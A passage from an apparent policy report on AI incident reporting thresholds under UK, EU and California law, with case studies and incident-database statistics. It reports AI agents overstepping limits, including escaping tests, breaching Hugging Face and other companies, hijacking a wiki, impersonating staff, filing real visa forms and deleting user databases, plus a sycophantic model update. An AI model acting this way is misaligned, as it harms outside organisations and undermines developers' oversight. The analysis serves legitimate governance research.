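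### Whether the AI Act applies to tests

The other disagreement is over whether the Act covers a breach that happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

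An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, however, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The Commission told Soares more broadly that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Both this and the official's position can hold if a developer must manage risks throughout training but the Commission intervenes only when something gets out. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no consensus. The Act regulates products and depends on ideas such as "placing on the market", which fit poorly when an unreleased model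 interacts with real systems.

The investigations might not resolve this. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Assessing risks and reporting incidents are separate duties, so the Commission could win a case about risk assessment without establishing that developers must report escapes from tests.

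The answer matters because most of the incidents that became public in 2026 happened during tests. If Scannell is right, the Act's reporting duty would have missed nearly all of them, however serious the harm. If the official is right, the duty could cover those that affected the EU market, but it would still exclude a model that escaped and did no damage there.

### Three incidents that outsiders brought to light

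OpenAI does not appear to have reported every incident to the AI Office. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems in May. RubyGems is an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had submitted no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

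The researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. Soares says that the Act required the missing report. The evidence does not establish this, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and on OpenAI's account there was hardly anything to report.

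A week earlier, Reuters had linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents took over a German-language website and used it as a discussion forum. OpenAI had not reported this incident to the AI Office either. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places an incident involving a wiki, apparently this one, below the Act's threshold.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, because it reported only the worst of the three incidents. This is plausible, but OpenAI may also have failed to recognise at the time what its agents were doing. In the formula from the first section, a low *t*, *d* or *r* could explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and only its internal records could show which.

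Google said on 18 September that, during a cybersecurity test run by an outside laboratory, a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies, apparently taking them to be part of the test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for a comment. If the model mistook the companies for part of the test, it was not deceiving Google, and SB 53's deception trigger would not apply.

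### Incidents that companies disclosed themselves

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government a month later, by email to a general public inbox. A month is twice the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident and ten times the 72 hours the NIS Regulations allow.

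OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation ended. The NIS Regulations avoid this problem by allowing incomplete reports.

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic disclosed that its model had gained access to three outside organisations, and it later published a detailed report. Public accounts do not show how long Anthropic had known. According to Mission Local, Meta has also publicised cases of its agents gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but the dates and the number of victims are unclear.

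In another of Anthropic's cases, a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department without breaking into any system. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load during tests in May and August, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted it, as Hoefer recounts. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, at least four months after the first applications.

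The last case involved Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models and is not a frontier developer. In October, it gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they attempted an attack and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, and *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) stresses that no regulator required them to.

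This case and Google's show a gap in who the laws cover. SB 53 and the AI Act place reporting duties on the companies that develop models, so an outside laboratory that runs a test has no duty to report. If the laboratory does not tell the developer about an incident, the developer may have nothing to report.

### The incidents compared with three thresholds

No UK authority has assessed any of these incidents under the NIS Regulations. The NIS column in the table below shows the result of unofficially applying the continuity test to the public facts, on the generous assumption that the Regulations covered each organisation whose systems the agents entered.

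For SB 53, only the Hugging Face entry records an official view. The others are based on the law's wording and publicly known facts, and are consistent with Fischer and Presta's judgement that no escape had clearly met California's definition by the end of November. For the AI Act, "disputed" means either that the facts are contested or that the incident was a cybersecurity breach, which is serious under the Commission's guidelines but is not in the Act's own list of harms.

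| Incident | Who disclosed it, and the delay | NIS continuity test (unofficial) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July; OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May | Not met: no known interruption of an essential service | Not met, according to Cal OES, though the deception trigger is arguable | Disputed: a breach with EU customers affected, but it began in a test |
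| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | Independent researchers, after more than three months | Not met: no known interruption | Not met: no injury or known deception of OpenAI | Disputed: OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the facts |
| OpenAI's agents and the German-language website | Reuters, after about three months or more | Not met: not an essential service | Not met: no injury | Not met, according to Hennis |
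| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | OpenAI told the Australian government after a month | Not met: a statistics portal, with no known effect on care | Not met: no injury or known deception of OpenAI | Not met: no known effect in the EU |
| Gemini and three companies | Google, after nearly two months and a newspaper's question | Not met: no known interruption | Not met: no injury, and apparently a mistake | Disputed: a breach, but during a test |
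| Anthropic's model and three organisations | Anthropic; delay unclear | Not met: no known interruption | Not met: no injury or known deception of Anthropic | Disputed: a breach, but during a test |
| Anthropic's model and the visa forms | Anthropic, at least four months after the first forms | Not met: no compromised systems | Not met: no injury | Not met: no known harm |
| Meta's agents and outside organisations | Meta; delay unclear | Not met: no known interruption | Not met: no known injury | Disputed: a breach, but few facts are public |
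| Trajectory Labs' test and Epoch AI | Both organisations, after two to six weeks | Not met: no known interruption | Not met: no injury | Not met: nobody was harmed |

None of the nine incidents clearly met any of the three thresholds. Five are disputed under the AI Act, which has the widest definition of the three.

Unlike many AI failures, at least six of these cases were incidents in the NIS sense, because agents gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems or took over a website, so it is the continuity test that excludes them.

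Even if the test were wider, the victim would be the one required to report, and it may know little about the attacker. Hugging Face could not at first say whose agent had attacked it.

Regulation 12 sets a separate test for digital services, which might produce a different result for Hugging Face if it counts as a cloud provider. The company would then have to report the breach if the agents compromised the confidentiality of data belonging to more than 15,000 UK users. The public accounts do not include the number of UK users affected.

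The voluntary US federal guidance on control incidents would probably have covered most of the nine incidents, because it can include an agent's significant uninstructed actions even when they harm no one outside. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. The visa applications are less certain, because a developer could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not significant.

### How representative the nine incidents are

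Nine is a small number. Even if these were a random sample of the incidents that matter, the true share above a threshold could be well above zero. If 28% of all incidents met it, the chance that none of nine would do so is

(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. Zero out of nine is therefore statistically compatible with a threshold that catches up to roughly a quarter of incidents.

The sample is not random either, because it contains only incidents that somebody made public. Four of the nine involve OpenAI, which received unusual scrutiny after July. Several rows combine separate events. The Gemini case involved three companies and could count as one incident or three, and the visa applications could count as one or 20.

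Publicity could bias the result in either direction. Journalists and researchers are more likely to notice serious incidents than minor ones, so the incidents that stayed private may be even further below the thresholds. But after the Hugging Face breach, reporters were looking for escaped agents, so this set would not include a death caused by a chatbot's advice, which the AI Act would probably require to be reported.

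These nine incidents are also poor evidence of how a threshold based on injury would perform on systems that the public uses, because at least six of them happened during testing or began there. Public accounts do not make clear whether the incidents involving the Medicare portal, the German-language website and Meta did too. Test failures seldom injure anyone, so an injury threshold will miss almost all of them. It could perform much better on systems in public use, where people can get hurt.

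The table is better evidence about cases where an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission and no physical harm follows. The result for these cases does not depend much on the sample, because SB 53 will almost always exclude such an intrusion unless the model also deceived its developer.

### How the authorities found out

Little of what the public knows about these incidents came from the reporting duties. GovAI observes that people learned about the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. In four of the nine cases, a victim, a researcher or a journalist either revealed the incident first or prompted the developer to reveal it.

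Companies sometimes told authorities more than the law required. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic told the US government about the visa forms. Voluntary reports can make up for part of what a threshold excludes, as with English hospitals. But a company that volunteers a report can choose when to send it and to whom, as the Medicare case showed.

The RubyGems case, the German-language website and the first visa applications, all from May, had the longest delays that can be dated. A deadline would shorten such delays only if the developer had noticed the incident. SB 53's 15 days begin at discovery, so a company that takes three months to work out what its agents did would still have 15 days to report it.

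Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, told it in October that weak security and safety practices at leading laboratories raised concerns that many incidents might be going unreported. No one has a reliable estimate of how many. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up its incident reporting and, on the same day, disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models.

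## What share of recorded AI incidents would be reportable

Nine incidents are too few to show what share of AI incidents a significance threshold would exclude. Public databases hold thousands more, mostly taken from the news, and one project has graded the harm caused by each incident it covers. Those grades suggest that, on a strict reading, 1% to 6% of recorded incidents caused death or injury, disruption of infrastructure or large financial loss, compared with 5% to 25% on a loose reading. The share among all incidents, including unrecorded ones, is probably lower.

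### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to send in news articles and other documents, which human editors check and group into incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions, so its contents depend on what a fairly small group of people reads.

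The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. Software groups news articles about the same event, and a language model classifies each event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or irrelevant.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT tracker takes its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of harm and severity.

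The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the UK think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for AI systems that act against their users' intentions. It searches conversation transcripts that users post online, so it can find events that newspapers never report. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a blog summary, gives the Observatory's total as 1,664 incidents by August 2026, including 306 in July.

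| Collection | What it counts | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | 1,460 incidents in the first half of the year, 1,600 in MIT's later count |
| OECD monitor | Incidents that caused harm and, separately, hazards | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of the year |
| MIT tracker | AIID's incidents, with grades for severity | 1,600 incidents |
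| Loss of Control Observatory | AI systems acting against users' intentions | 1,664 incidents by August |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count many incidents twice. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AIID and OECD records with those of AIAAIC, another public repository. Merging duplicates and removing OECD entries in which no harm had occurred left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

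The choice of collection matters a great deal. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), 86% came from the OECD monitor and 4% from AIID.

### What the severity grades imply

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is the most useful of these for estimating a reportable share. It grades ten types of harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), with separate grades for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the description.

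Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June. They did not publish the number of incidents at every grade, but they gave each type of harm a summary score, from which it is possible to recover the average grade. The data contain six possible grades, because a few incidents have a 0. The score is the area under a curve that rises by one sixth at each grade, so an incident with grade *g* contributes (*g* + 0.5)/6 to the average. Rearranging gives

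average grade = 6 × score − 0.5.

The score for direct physical harm is 0.2730, so the average grade is 1.138. If almost all of the 1,498 incidents have a grade of at least 1, their grades add up to about 207 points more than if every incident had a grade of 1. An incident with a grade of 4 accounts for three of those points, so at most 69 incidents can have a grade of 4 or 5. If no incident had a grade above 2, 207 could have a grade of 2.

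Grades of 0 seem to be rare. The average grade for direct environmental harm is 0.9994, almost exactly what it would be if every incident were graded 1, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident graded above 1 for that type of harm in an earlier version of the data.

The estimate for direct financial harm can be closer, because Giudici and colleagues also report that 1,166 incidents had a grade of 1 and ten had a grade of 5. These counts and the average grade mean that between 82 and 154 incidents had a grade of 3 or higher.

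The grades that correspond to a legal threshold are less obvious. In the tracker, a 2018 incident that harmed warehouse workers has a 2 for direct physical harm, and one that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4. A loose reading should start at 2 for physical harm, because a single injury can be enough under some laws. Starting higher makes sense for financial loss, because hardly any law requires reports of small losses.

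| Direct harm | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Grade 4 or 5: up to 69 incidents (5%) | Grade 2 or higher: 52 to 207 (3–14%) |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Grade 4 or 5: up to 4 (0.3%) | Grade 2 or higher: up to 13 (1%) |
| Financial loss | Grade 5: 10 (0.7%) | Grade 3 or higher: 82 to 154 (5–10%) |
| At least one of these | 10 to 83 (1–6%) | 82 to 374 (5–25%) |

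These ranges follow from the scores published by Giudici and colleagues, who did not calculate the ranges themselves. In the last row, the low figures apply if the harms overlap as much as possible, and the high figures apply if no incident caused more than one type of harm.

The infrastructure row comes closest to the UK's continuity test. Even on the loose reading, no more than about 1% of recorded incidents directly disrupted infrastructure. A rule for AI developers that copied the continuity test would therefore exclude about 99% of the incidents in AIID.

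The share under the EU AI Act could be much higher, because the Act also covers breaches of fundamental rights. If every incident graded 3 or higher for direct harm to civil rights counted, the loose ceiling would rise from 25% to about 45%. The Act also includes indirect harm, which would raise the share somewhat further. But Mengesha and colleagues argue that the Act's definition still leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

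Under California's SB 53, the share is probably close to zero, because an injury counts only if it results from an event such as loss of control of a frontier model. Malicious actors are the largest category in the June data, with 567 of the 1,498 incidents, but cloning someone's voice to steal money, for example, does not involve loss of control of the model. Some of the physical harm also does not involve frontier models. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 75 incidents with self-driving cars in AIID up to February 2025.

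The grades are uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it has not completed a systematic validation study. A model also cannot grade harm that the news report left out. In 8% of cases in the collection of incidents involving children, the reports contained too little information to classify the harm to individuals.

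### Why news reports overstate the reportable share

An incident enters a news-based database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved and tells a journalist or another source that the database draws on. Deaths are far more likely than minor failures to meet these conditions.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots in the US encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations in 2025, while AIID had 12 matching entries for that year. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, applied this percentage to users of all chatbots, and multiplied the result by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests. Of the 12 AIID entries, six were about individuals who had died by suicide, harmed themselves or considered suicide, three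 described safety tests, and three were general stories about the problem.

Half of the matching entries therefore involved an identifiable person at serious risk, and several would probably meet a threshold based on death or injury. The share of the 4 million conversations that led to a death or injury must be far smaller. The 4 million estimate may well be too high, because OpenAI's tests used difficult conversations and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. But even if it is a hundred times too high, AIID recorded only about one such conversation in 3,000.

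Self-driving cars allow a comparison between AIID and mandatory reports. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, which is a very low threshold. From 2019 to early 2025, AIID recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state's regulator received as many as 22 collision reports. Abraham and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two monthly counts (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). AIID is therefore a poor guide even to whether collisions are becoming more or less common.

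Near misses are also scarce in these collections, although AIID's definition includes "near harm". The OECD's 5,312 hazards make up 37% of its entries, but a hazard can be a general warning about a weakness rather than an event that nearly hurt someone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses comparable to the systems in other high-risk industries.

AIID also contains almost no failures during testing. The MIT Initiative found that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year happened before a system's release, whereas at least six of the nine incidents from 2026 happened or began during tests. The incidents in AIID are therefore very different from those that prompted calls for wider reporting.

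Many potential problems end up in security databases instead. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combined 6,297 security records with 342 incidents of harm from AIAAIC. Security advisories describe weaknesses that attackers could use, whether or not anyone has done so. The ratio partly reflects which databases the researchers chose, but adding even some of these records to the total would greatly reduce the reportable share.

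Trivial entries, by contrast, make the reportable share look smaller than it would be among incidents that matter. Duplicates could distort the share in either direction. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 OECD entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three separate incidents remained after they removed repeats and general stories. Some repeats arise because the monitor only groups articles published within four days of each other, so a lawsuit months after a death can appear as a new incident. Such repeats exaggerate the share of serious incidents. In the other direction, the OECD logged the Observatory's July figures as one entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), although the story covered more than 300 incidents.

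### How uncertain the total is

Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, but if the same percentage applied, the 1,498 incidents in the June data would imply a total of about 50,000. The total would be about 150,000 at 1% and 15,000 at 10%.

A larger total does not by itself change the reportable share. What matters is how much more often reportable incidents become public than other incidents do:

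share of all incidents = share of recorded incidents × (publicity rate for all incidents ÷ publicity rate for reportable incidents).

If 3% of reportable incidents and 3% of all incidents become public, the 25% at the top of the loose range stays at 25%. If half of reportable incidents become public but only 3% of all incidents do, it falls to 1.5%. The second assumption seems more accurate for deaths, but perhaps not for large financial losses, which a company may prefer to keep quiet. The plausible range for all incidents is therefore so wide that quoting one number would be misleading.

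### A threshold that companies already face

A significance threshold can leave incidents unreported even when they are already public. US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that provided or used the systems, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%).

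The companies did not necessarily break the law in the other 98% of cases, because the rule covers risks to investors and does not require companies to report each incident. Most of these events had appeared in the press, so the companies probably knew about them. The low figure must therefore come mainly from what the rule requires.

Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation, compared with 33% of system failures. A threshold based on losses to investors misses harm to the public, much as one based on interruptions misses espionage.

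Coverage was also limited, since only 2,230 of the 9,001 pooled incidents involved a registered company. OpenAI was outside the sample because it is private, but it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### When the threshold is the main cause of missing reports

The four-step chain from the first section can show when changing the threshold would help most. The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of AI failure, each with 10,000 incidents that matter. The lower rows show how many reports the authority would receive if one share rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

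| | Agents that break out of tests | Harmful advice from chatbots | Failures at companies that are not frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (*c*) | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Threshold (*t*) | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Detection (*d*) | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Reporting (*r*) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Reports received** | **320** | **64** | **100** |
| If the law covered every organisation | 400 | 80 | 2,000 |
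| If there were no threshold | 3,200 | 128 | 200 |
| If companies detected every incident | 640 | 3,200 | 200 |
| If companies reported everything they had to | 400 | 80 | 125 |

Raising a share to 100% multiplies the number of reports by one divided by that share, so the smallest share is the main constraint. This is the threshold for the agents, detection for chatbot advice, and coverage for failures at other companies. Abolishing the threshold for chatbot advice would add only 64 reports.

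The figure of 3,200 for agents is too high, because the rates of detection and reporting would probably fall without a threshold. Of the 8,000 incidents at covered companies, 7,200 fall below the threshold. If developers noticed 10% of these and reported half of those they noticed, removing the threshold would add 360 reports, for a total of 680. Keeping the threshold but detecting every incident above it would produce 640 reports, nearly as many.

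Real figures for detection are rare. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Failures in running services should be easier to spot than a bad answer in a private conversation. For harm from such answers, *d* could easily be lower than *t*.

### What coding would give a better estimate

The MIT grades measure harm, but no collection with published results records everything needed to apply a legal threshold. For each incident, researchers would need to code:

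- whether the harm happened or only could have happened;
- the number of deaths and injuries, and the amount of money lost;
- which service stopped, for how long and for how many users;
- whether a frontier model was involved, who developed it and who was using it;
- whether the incident happened in testing, internal use or public use;
- whether the model lost control, deceived its developer or followed a user's instructions;
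- when the developer found out, and how.

Two papers have begun some of this work. *Whose Risks Count?* identifies the organisations that provided and used each system. Its main language model's labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes an AIAAIC dataset in which experts labelled each harm as actual or potential, the distinction most current laws depend on.

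Researchers could estimate the share from a random sample instead of coding every incident. If the true share were around 5%, a sample of about 460 would estimate it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Researchers should also count separately the incidents with too little information to classify, because treating them as harmless would understate the share.

Such a sample would still include only incidents that became public. To estimate the reportable share of all incidents, researchers would have to code a second sample, drawn from developers' internal logs, in the same way.

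## Where the comparison with critical infrastructure holds and where it fails

The UK has years of experience with a significance threshold under the NIS Regulations, but these were written for hospitals, power stations and water companies. Some causes of the reporting gap under the regulations apply almost unchanged to AI developers. AI differs in other respects, and most of those differences make the gap larger.

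### What carries over

Under both the NIS Regulations and the AI laws, the organisation that had the incident first decides whether it was serious enough to report. It can in effect make that decision when it classifies the event. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the dormant German-language website they took over. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company treated this as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and as similar to cases it had already published. It handled the Hugging Face breach under its procedure for security incidents. The distinction is defensible, but a company that classifies an event as a research finding may never consider whether it has to report it.

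Euractiv had counted the website among the incidents that OpenAI did not report. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission has confirmed receiving a report about it but would not say when OpenAI sent it.

Vague thresholds make it easier for an organisation to judge in its own favour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how American car makers denied that problems were related to safety when it was unclear which documents about safety defects they had to give the regulator. One later recalled vehicles for the fault it had disputed. "Significant" in the NIS Regulations and "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53 leave similar room for argument.

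Reporting also carries risks in both fields. UK operators feared fines, and Wei and Heim expect AI companies to fear legal trouble and falling behind competitors. Arnold and Llerena add that when most reporting is voluntary, a company that shares information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

Outsiders often cannot see the event either. Customers of a water company would not notice someone spying inside its control network. The American broadcaster PBS reported that two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's model entered had not detected the intrusion until Anthropic told them. These shared problems lower *d* and *r* in the formula, whatever the threshold.

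### Harm while the service runs normally

A continuity test measures interruption. Interruption is a fair proxy for harm in electricity or water, where the main danger is that supply stops, but a poor one for AI, because a model usually has to be working to do damage.

Suppose an AI assistant has 3 million UK users and counts as a digital service under the NIS Regulations. This is a generous assumption, since ICO's *What is NIS?* lists only search engines, marketplaces and cloud computing. If the assistant goes down for 20 minutes, the outage comes to

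3,000,000 users × 20/60 hours = 1,000,000 user-hours.

That is above the threshold of 750,000, so the provider must report the incident even if the only harm was a slight delay to people's emails.

The result depends on who counts as affected. The ICO lets providers count the people they have contracts with or estimate the number from previous traffic. If a provider estimates from its traffic records that only 300,000 people would have used the assistant during those 20 minutes, the outage comes to 100,000 user-hours and falls below the threshold.

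Suppose that an agent running on the same assistant breaks into one company's system and copies its product designs. The assistant stays online throughout, so the intrusion causes no lost user-hours.

The ICO's other thresholds might still catch it:

- **Data.** The full wording, which DAC Beachcroft reproduces, covers data that the service "stores or transmits", if the loss affects more than 15,000 UK users. An agent that sent 20,000 customer records through the assistant's servers might meet this. The provider could reply that the records belonged to another company's service and that the people in them were not its users.
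- **Damage.** One UK user must suffer more than £850,000 of damage. A customer whose own agent wrecks its database is clearly a user, but a stranger whose system the agent broke into may not be.
- **Risk.** A risk to public safety or to life is enough, and this threshold does not mention users.

A continuity test would therefore leave a larger gap for AI than for infrastructure. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), which the OECD monitor recorded in July 2026, describes a model that deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent. The incident involved no outage, so a continuity test would not have captured it.

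The current AI laws avoid this problem because they measure harm, but they may still miss some losses of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that "property" in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, a deleted database would not count as harm to property.

The UK Bill might narrow the gap slightly. As Ali and Hicks quote it, the version introduced in 2025 covers adverse effects on the "operation or security" of systems, while the current definition mentions only security. An AI tool that corrupts a hospital's records by mistake would fit the new wording more easily, but bad advice from a chatbot that is working as usual might still not fit.

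### Harm to third parties

When a hospital's computers fail, its own patients are at risk, and its staff can see what is happening to them. But an AI agent can harm an organisation that has never dealt with the agent's developer. Hugging Face, for example, was not a participant in OpenAI's test.

The reporting gap is larger for AI than under NIS because AI systems can harm people who do not use them. The continuity test counts only users of the service that failed, so it ignores this harm. The developer may also have no way of learning about it, since the people harmed do not know whom to complain to.

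However, victims who do notice an incident have little reason to protect the developer's reputation. Hugging Face, for example, announced the breach before OpenAI did. The authorities learn of the incident from such an announcement, but it does not count as a report under the mandatory duty.

### One model, many small failures

A single model can serve thousands of deployers, the organisations that build it into their own products or work. Suppose 100 English hospital trusts use the same model to summarise referral letters, and it leaves out an urgent finding for ten patients at each trust. Even if these errors counted as NIS incidents, no trust would meet the threshold of more than 50 patients at risk, although 1,000 patients would be at risk in total.

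Financial losses can also stay below the threshold. If an agent's mistakes cost 10,000 UK users £5,000 each, the total is £50 million, but no user has lost £850,000 and fewer than 15,000 users are affected.

The NIS Regulations have a version of this problem when many operators depend on one supplier. But a supplier's outage usually hits its customers at once, and they all notice, whereas errors in a model's output appear one at a time, in different places, and each looks like an isolated mistake. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident can be scattered among cloud providers, downstream developers and the makers of applications, so none of these groups sees all the signs.

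Complaints may not reach the developer either. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. If people treat AI products the same way, most complaints will stop at the deployer.

The gap is therefore larger than under NIS if each deployer judges only its own failures. It could be smaller if the developer had to add up failures across deployers, because all requests to a model the developer hosts pass through its servers. No NIS operator has a comparable view of its whole sector.

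### Failures during testing or internal use

NIS regulators lose little by ignoring tests, because a power company can usually test new software without connecting it to the grid. But an AI model under test may gain access to outside systems on its own. Developers also run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to *Scaling Securely*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. During that time, almost nobody outside the company can observe what the models do.

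The gap is larger here, mainly because coverage is uncertain. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act, including the unreleased model's part. This argument would not work for an incident involving only unreleased models.

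California's law covers internal use, but only of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI found no public data confirming whether the unreleased model exceeded that figure. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous abilities will probably fall below it.

### Uncertain attribution to a model

Under the NIS Regulations, the cause of an interruption does not matter. Most AI reporting duties apply only if an AI system led to the harm, so someone must establish the connection first.

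In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treated a malfunction as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test is broad, but it requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. If a doctor accepts a model's wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, the developer could argue that the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. If an attacker used AI, the victim may not know which model was involved, or even that one was.

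Even when a model's role is obvious, the reason for its behaviour may not be. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an update that made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery.

Uncertainty about whether a model caused an incident makes the reporting gap larger than under NIS. A developer that is unsure can leave the incident unreported, and a less honest one can use the uncertainty as an excuse.

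### Open-weight models with no developer watching

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no requests, keeps no logs and cannot switch the model off. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this prevents developers from observing incidents, so reporting should extend along the whole supply chain.

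Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated the danger in June 2026 with a computer worm, powered by publicly available models, that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Open-weight models can also misbehave without a malicious user. Tech Policy Press reports that cybersecurity researchers found Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped its test environment, although it did not enter anyone else's site.

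If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would probably learn about it from the news. The developer's *d* in the formula is close to zero, so lowering the threshold would bring in almost no reports.

The NIS Regulations handle this situation better because they place the reporting duty on the organisation that runs a system, whoever made the software. SB 53 and the AI Act's duty for general-purpose models rely on the developer. The reporting gap for open-weight models is therefore larger than under NIS, more because of who must report than because of how serious an incident must be.

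Open weights can help after an incident because outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. Victims can also use open-weight models to investigate. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, safety filters on commercial models blocked the work, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the research group MINT Lab (2026).

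### Few developers, central logs and a model that can run again

Three features of frontier AI should make reporting easier than it is in critical infrastructure.

One difference is that there are few frontier AI developers. The NIS Regulations cover 1,128 organisations, which answer to about a dozen authorities with different thresholds. MINT Lab describes two rival bills in the US House of Representatives as covering "the same handful of labs". One authority could know every frontier developer by name and interpret the law the same way for all of them. Few developers could plausibly say they did not know they had a duty, whereas many UK digital service providers could. This raises *c*, but with so few companies, one company's narrow reading of the law can also remove a large share of all reports.

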